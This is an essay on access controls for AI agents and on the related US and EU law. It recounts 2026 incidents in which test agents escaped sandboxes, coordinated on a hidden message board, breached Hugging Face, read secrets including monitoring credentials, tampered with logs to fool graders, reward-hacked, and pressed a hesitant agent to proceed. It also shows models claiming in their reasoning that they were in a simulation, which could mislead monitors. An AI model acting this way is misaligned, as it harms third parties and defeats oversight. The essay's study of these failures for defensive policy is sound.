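If an AI agent using Dr. Osei's login had exported those 40 training logs at 23:20, the audit trail would have looked the same. Leading developers now let agents run experiments, read logs and hold credentials, under rules mostly written when every account belonged to a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by April the company was using autonomous agents at a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring did not suit.

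The incidents of 2026 suggest that agents need tighter limits than staff on what they can change, send out and log in to. It is less clear that they need tighter limits on what they can read.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion unfolded

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to decide which safeguards they need. The July intrusion began in one of these tests, ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off many of the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do, and relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to contain them.

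The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. The table follows the report's timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
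|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes on an internal server that supplies software packages, then reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | A security alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
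| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | In separate activity, read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and the next day it connected them with the intrusion |

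The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data and that their activity inside the company did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The company's two accounts, both from 26 August, largely agree. In its blog post, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in its technical report it says only that they "could have".

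The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board a team had seen in May. Better communication might have fixed that. On 27 June, however, the responders traced the alert to the message board and the test behind it, but they had no rule about when to stop, and the test continued.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents read the secrets at about 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Even if paging someone had taken half an hour, responders following that rule would have paused the tests more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets. But the rule is part of a new monitoring system, and the July alert came from a different tool, so OpenAI would need to apply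 the deadline to both.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI already used software to read the reasoning of many of its agents and flag worrying behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models like Astra, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from the incident, and an unfamiliar kind of attack would be a harder test.

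OpenAI is also limiting what agents can reach. It removed a login that many tests had shared, and is moving untrusted code into stronger sandboxes, closing routes to the internet and adding tripwires. It is also building a tool that can halt a whole class of tests at once, and defining who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In training, it is rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

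### What Anthropic found in its own incidents

Claude models entered outside companies' systems in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents.

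Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations.

One of the September findings suggests that written rules can restrain AI agents. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed moments from the incident, the model took some action against the target about 69% of the time. A notice on the target's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those actions were reading. A firm prohibition in the model's instructions reduced it to zero. Clear instructions take little effort to write, so developers should always give them.

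Instructions alone are not a reliable limit on AI agents, because models differ. Mythos 5 kept attacking systems when Anthropic made it clearer that they were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads reasoning afterwards. An agent writes its own reasoning, just as staff write the stated purpose in an audit trail, so both records have the same weakness. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests.

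The oldest of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because nobody realised that another set of tests also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The evidence had existed for months before anyone knew to look for it, as with Google's records of Linwei Ding.

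### The test with a weakened sandbox

In a test reported in November, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. The newer models, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, did so in 3.1% and 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

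The improvement on Mythos 5 is large enough to detect with a few dozen scenarios per model. We can learn almost nothing from the gap between the two newer models, because reliably distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take more than 100,000 scenarios for each.

The test measures whether a model takes advantage of access that somebody has left open, which matters because people often leave access open. It doesn't show whether the model could break out of a sound sandbox, or how often it would come across open access in ordinary work. Even a low rate of misuse can produce many incidents. If a company's agents came across an exposed credential 1,000 times a day and misused it 3.1% of the time, the company would have 31 incidents a day.

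The models may also have realised they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's separate audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little or nothing about how this changed the model's behaviour.

A model may behave worse in a hacking exercise when it notices that it is being tested, although Hobbhahn found less covert misbehaviour when models noticed a test. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every one of those runs, the model had correctly judged that the situation was at least partly fake. So the 3.1% could be too low or too high as a guide to what Mythos 5.2 would do in a real system with the same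 weaknesses.

### How agents differ from staff

Access rules for staff depend on assumptions about people that often fail for agents.

| | A member of staff | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ding copied Google's files over about a year | OpenAI's agents went from running code on part of one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours |
| Number | One person uses each account | About 1,200 agents used the message board in July |
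| Credentials | Usually the person's own | Many of OpenAI's tests used the same login |
| Deterrence | May lose a job or go to prison | Has no job or liberty to lose |
| Responsibility | Usually lies with the account holder | May lie with whoever started the run, wrote the task, trained the model or built the sandbox |

A company that asks two employees to approve a request assumes they probably won't both be dishonest or make the same mistake. Two copies of one AI model have the same training and probably many of the same faults, so approval by a second copy adds little protection.

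During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, which shows that copies don't always behave alike, but their refusals did not stop the others.

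Training is the closest equivalent to deterrence for an agent, and at OpenAI it sometimes encouraged the wrong behaviour. The company's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden program. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for doing so, which made similar cheating more likely. A developer can penalise cheating in training only if it notices it, whereas an employee may hold back for fear of being found out later.

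### Four rules for an agent's account

These differences suggest four rules, which are inferences from the incidents and not an established standard. The simplest is that an agent should never use a researcher's login. Suppose Dr. Osei asks an agent to find the fault in training run 41. The agent would get its own account, which names her as its owner and lets it read that run's logs but not export them. If it tried to export 40 other logs, the system would refuse, and the audit trail would show that the agent had tried.

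OpenAI's agents shared a login that gave all of them permission to write to the same server, so they were able to use it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Separate identities would probably have saved METR's investigators much of the work of tracing messages on the July board to the agents that wrote them.

An agent's credentials should also expire when its task ends, usually within hours. A researcher may reasonably keep access to a checkpoint for a week, but that is far too long for agents that can take over several clusters in half a day. Expiry won't help if an agent steals the key used to issue credentials, because it can then issue itself new ones. That happened on 13 July, and six days later agents from a different model used material left over from the theft to regain administrator access. A developer therefore has to keep such keys out of agents' reach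 and replace them after any suspected theft.

No agent should be able to change the records that people or software use to judge it, or the settings of its monitors. OpenAI found that agents had tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. It says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. But agents did read the monitoring tool's credentials on 19 July, which brought them uncomfortably close to the system meant to catch them.

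Agents shouldn't be able to read answer keys or live monitoring rules either, but this conflicts with their task if they are asked to find faults in the monitoring. They could instead work on a copy of the monitoring system, using records from other models' runs. A similar conflict arises when an agent studies its own model, as when METR's agents used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack that the same model had joined. A person, or a model from another developer, could repeat a random sample of the analysis.

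Every agent needs a named human owner who knows what it is for and receives its alerts, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The number of agents per owner also needs a limit. If one person owned 1,200 agents and the monitoring raised a false alarm on 1% of them each day, the owner would have 12 false alarms to check. At two hours each, that would take 24 hours.

The owner should not be the only person who can stop a run, because the owner probably wants the result. Other responders also need that power, and they should use it unless there is a good reason not to. In June, on-call staff had to decide whether stopping the test was necessary. Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, they would have to confirm there was no real problem before letting it continue.

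### What tight limits would cost

Researchers have good reason to worry that such limits would remove much of what makes agents useful. An agent can search years of logs overnight and follow a lead into places its owner would never have thought to look. If a one-hour search needs six approvals that take ten minutes each, it takes two hours. If one request arrives at midnight and nobody answers until eight, the researcher gains little by running the search overnight.

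The companies' security work has cost money and slowed research and product development. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and Axios lists a delay to the release of Astra among the effects of its safety review. In an effort that began in April, before the July disclosures, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. After the incidents, it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

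Much of that disruption may be temporary. By 31 August, Anthropic was running its internal hacking tests again and had resumed most of the training. Neither company says how much slower its agents work once the controls are in place. A developer could measure this by giving agents the same past research questions under loose and tight permissions, much like the trial suggested for outside evaluators.

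A hacking test is meant to show what an agent can do, so it makes sense to switch off filters that make the model refuse to hack, as OpenAI did. This doesn't justify leaving open a route to the internet, since the agent can demonstrate its skill on the intended target without one. Tests that do need the internet could run separately, with live monitors that can stop them.

For ordinary research, developers could keep much of an agent's value by letting it read widely while tightly restricting what it can write or send. In one respect an agent is a safer reader than a person, because a model normally retains nothing from a run unless the agent saved it somewhere or the developer later trains on the transcript. The developer can also record everything the agent does, which would be intrusive for staff.

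An agent in a sealed environment could reasonably have access to more training logs than most employees, as long as someone has removed any passwords and users' conversations. A person would check the agent's findings before releasing them from the environment, and its transcript would carry the same sensitivity label as the most sensitive file the agent had read. The agent should also be unable to write to storage that other agents can read. The message board at OpenAI began when an agent left a note asking for a missing file.

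## What the law forbids, requires and protects

A developer writes most of the access rules for its staff and agents. The law determines what can happen to someone who copies a file without permission, and it sometimes overrides those rules. Courts can order a company to hand over files, regulators can demand to inspect them, and employees can report some concerns to officials whatever their contracts say. In the United States, no law clearly lets an employee take a company's secrets to a private evaluator such as METR.

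### Copying logs that one may read

Suppose Dr. Osei's employer lets her read any training log but has a written rule against taking copies home. The software doesn't enforce the rule, and she exports 40 logs to her own laptop. US federal laws on computer misuse and trade secrets might apply.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to obtain information by using a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding one's authorisation. Courts disagreed for years about what "exceeding" meant, until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, though he was entitled to use it only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the Act. Under the ruling, a person exceeds their authorisation by entering a part of the computer that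 is off limits to them. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, someone who may obtain information for one purpose does not break the Act by obtaining it for another.

The Supreme Court calls this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. Dr. Osei was allowed to open the logs, so the gate was up and she has not broken the Act, whatever she plans to do with them. She probably would have broken it if she had used a colleague's password to open a folder closed to her.

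According to Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, the majority objected that a broader reading of the law would make guilt depend on how an employer had phrased its policy. In practice, the ruling shifts much of the power to define the crime from whoever writes the staff handbook to whoever sets the file permissions. A developer that mistakenly leaves a sensitive folder open to all staff may lose this law's protection if an employee takes the contents.

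In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court left open whether a written rule alone can put files off limits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been to bring "exceeds authorized access" charges only where code or configuration separates the parts of a computer that a user may access from those the user may not. The department can change that policy, and it doesn't bind a company that sues under the Act.

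Trade-secret law depends much more on motive. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Training logs could easily qualify, although a company that let everyone export them would find it harder to prove that it had taken such measures. To convict someone of ordinary theft for copying a trade secret without authorisation, prosecutors must show that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must show that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The espionage case against Linwei Ding failed on this point.

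An employer can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or for breach of contract, without having to prove that the employee wanted anyone to profit.

| Why Dr. Osei copied the logs | Trade-secret crime | Claim by her employer |
|---|---|---|
| To work on the train | No, because she meant no harm | Possible for breach of contract, though a warning is more likely |
| To help a rival company | Probably, with up to 10 years in prison | Strong |
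| To help a foreign government | Probably, with up to 15 years in prison | Strong |
| To show a private safety evaluator | Unlikely, if she wanted nobody to gain economically | Quite strong, unless an exception protects her |

The employer's rule therefore determines whether the copying was authorised, but not whether it was a crime. The last row is the difficult case for safety researchers. Dr. Osei would probably avoid prison, but she could still be fired and lose a lawsuit.

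These laws apply poorly to AI agents because both depend on a person's state of mind. If an agent exported the logs without Dr. Osei's knowledge, she would probably have committed no offence, and nobody can prosecute the agent. Developers therefore have less legal protection against agents than against staff, which is another reason to rely on technical limits.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and in 1999 the House of Lords held that permission to open some customers' accounts did not extend to other accounts of the same kind. English law does not treat confidential information as property that can be stolen, so the UK has no general offence of trade-secret theft. But the National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for taking trade secrets for a foreign power. In the EU, a 2016 directive on trade secrets makes unauthorised copying unlawful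 and lets the owner sue, but leaves criminal penalties to each country.

### What developers have to secure and report

These laws punish the person who takes a file. Newer laws put duties on the developer, and the American ones mostly concern model weights.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words. Illinois's SB 315 is largely similar to both laws but also requires audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of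 practice to show how they comply with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Security | Publish and follow a plan for unreleased weights | The same | Largely the same | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure; the code adds insider threats |
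| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No annual audit, but the code expects outside evaluation of many models |
| Material named | Weights | Weights | Weights, in the definition of an incident | Weights in many detailed controls; the general duty is broader |

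None of the three state laws mentions training logs, transcripts, system prompts or stored passwords in its security wording. Even theft of the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in California and New York only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the Illinois General Assembly text *SB0315 Engrossed* has the same condition. If someone stole an unreleased model and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not clearly have to report the theft under any of the three, so a regulator might not learn of it until someone had been injured or killed.

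California's law might also not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents stole credentials and code, but the harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their records during a test of hacking, not deception, and lawyers could disagree about whether that qualifies.

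California and New York can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, so a developer that uses its framework to promise restricted access to training logs must keep that promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise promising as little as possible.

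The EU's wording is wider. Delaney and colleagues quote the code's requirement to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Signatories must describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office and report any serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. The code expressly counts cyberattacks and the copying of weights as such breaches, but it is less certain whether the theft of logs alone would count. Companies that don't sign the code still have to show that they comply with the Act.

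Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Auditors there are entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, which could include logs, but the developer can make them read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These conditions resemble the clean room that Gomez and colleagues describe. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The auditors check whether the company follows its own framework, so a company that commits to little in its framework would pass more easily.

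### The European Commission's powers and inquiries

An embedded evaluator in the United States stays only as long as the developer agrees, whereas the European Commission can demand access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It allows the Commission to ask for a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", but each request has to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

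The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of the investigators' own access, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. The company then couldn't use the log to work out what the investigators suspect, as it could in a monitored clean room. But if somebody stole an investigator's login, the company would have no record of what the thief opened. It would be sensible for the Commission to keep its own log and give an independent body the latest code from its hash chain.

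The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must check their security and independence. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, would count in the assessment but wouldn't automatically exclude it.

Nobody outside the Commission yet knows how it will use these powers against the companies whose agents broke into other systems. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission began on 1 September by asking more than 30 companies general questions about safety, security and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,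 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the first requests under the Act cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

By 6 December the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected proceedings to open in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

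The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to them. Stanciuc's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission would have a better case for any model already on sale in the EU when the incident happened. Its case looks weakest for OpenAI's prototype, which was never meant for release.

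If the exemption covers these tests, the Act will be weakest while a developer's most capable models are available only to its own staff and agents.

### Whom an employee may tell

California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law's safety rules. The company may not punish the employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. It also can't use a contract to prevent such reports.

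The protection is fairly strong for people who qualify. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights. But an engineer outside safety who happens to find a problem may not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, although an exception lets employers act against staff who reveal trade secrets.

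Illinois protects whistleblowers too. New York's RAISE Act has no such section.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects individuals, including contractors and embedded evaluators. They are not liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same applies to revealing a secret in a court document filed under seal. This protection is limited because much of what worries safety researchers is legal. For example, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read may be dangerous without breaking any law.

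The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through work, and it has applied to the AI Act since August 2026. They can report inside the company or to the authorities, and can go public in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. Each EU country puts the directive into its own law, so a researcher in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it.

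| Law or bill | What someone may report | Who may receive it | Does it cover a private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the safety rules | State and federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | No |
| US trade-secret immunity | A suspected violation of law | Officials, a lawyer, or a court under seal | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of EU law | The employer and authorities; sometimes the public | Not as a recipient in its own right |
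| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | No list of recipients | Arguably, if the purpose was to protect the public interest |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | A breach of federal AI law, a serious danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology | Regulators, Congress, managers | No |

The EU's trade-secret exception comes closest. It would give the employee a defence if the company sued over the secret, but it would not by itself stop the company from firing them. In the US, the immunity allows "indirect" disclosure to officials, so a person might argue that an evaluator was passing the information on to them. Relying on that argument without first asking a lawyer would be risky, and the immunity covers asking one.

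Charlie Bullock's view that no law protects disclosures to private safety groups therefore looks right for the American laws discussed here. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers may well have been covered employees, but METR and Redwood Research are not on California's list of recipients for protected disclosures. A developer can authorise its staff to talk to an evaluator, as Anthropic has done with METR, and they then need no legal exception for those conversations.

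Neither of two pending US bills would clearly change this. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and far more employees than SB 53, but it does not include evaluators among the people who may receive disclosures. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A board with expert staff could give worried employees a knowledgeable official to talk to, reducing the need for private evaluators. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

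### Taking documents as well as speaking

Legal protection for reporting a danger does not necessarily extend to copying documents as evidence, though an employee who reports without evidence may not be believed. SB 53 protects "disclosing" information and doesn't mention taking documents. The federal immunity covers disclosing a secret but expressly does not excuse unlawful access to material.

American judges tend to ask whether the employee took only what the report needed. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. The judge refused to dismiss the case because of the immunity, since nobody had yet established what he took or how he had used it, and ordered him to hand the documents over. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), another federal judge let a bank's internal auditor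 defend his copying of bank records as whistleblowing, but left open whether he had taken more than was reasonable.

The EU's rule is clearer. A whistleblower is not liable for obtaining the information unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, such as hacking.

If one of Dr. Osei's logs showed that her company had hidden a dangerous fault, she would have a reasonable case for giving that log to her lawyer. She would have a much weaker case for giving her lawyer the other 39, and a weaker one still for keeping them on her laptop for a year in case they became useful.

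### Should the law create a safe harbour?

A safe harbour would protect people who follow set conditions from lawsuits, prosecution or dismissal. Security research offers a partial model. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their public products in good faith. Both ideas mainly concern outsiders testing products, so a safe harbour for staff who share a developer's unpublished secrets would go much further.

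Its supporters can point to the gap in the table above. An official with the power to act may not know enough to judge whether a training record is alarming, and an evaluator who could judge it may have no right to hear about it. An employee who could get an expert opinion early might also drop a mistaken concern before making a formal complaint. The people best placed to spot a danger may be unwilling to risk their careers on a court's view of what was reasonable.

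Opponents can reply that a court can compensate a fired employee but can't recover a leaked secret, and that even an evaluator as careful as METR has had security incidents. They can also object that developers might respond by letting fewer staff read sensitive files, leaving fewer people able to notice a fault. This objection seems underrated, because a law meant to help safety researchers could reduce what they see at work.

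The law could address many of these concerns by limiting recipients to evaluators on an official register who meet a security standard, requiring discussions to be confidential, and excluding weights, passwords and users' conversations. The EU already has a starting point, since the Commission may keep a standing list of independent experts and must check their security before appointing them. Those experts currently evaluate models for the Commission and don't take reports from worried staff.

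There is a stronger case for protecting people who tell an evaluator about a log than for protecting people who copy it. Dr. Osei could tell a registered evaluator which log to look at, and why, without taking it out of the building. The evaluator could then ask the developer for it or alert a regulator with the power to demand it. The developer might delete the log first, so the law would also need to make it preserve any file named in a report, starting on the day it learns of the request.
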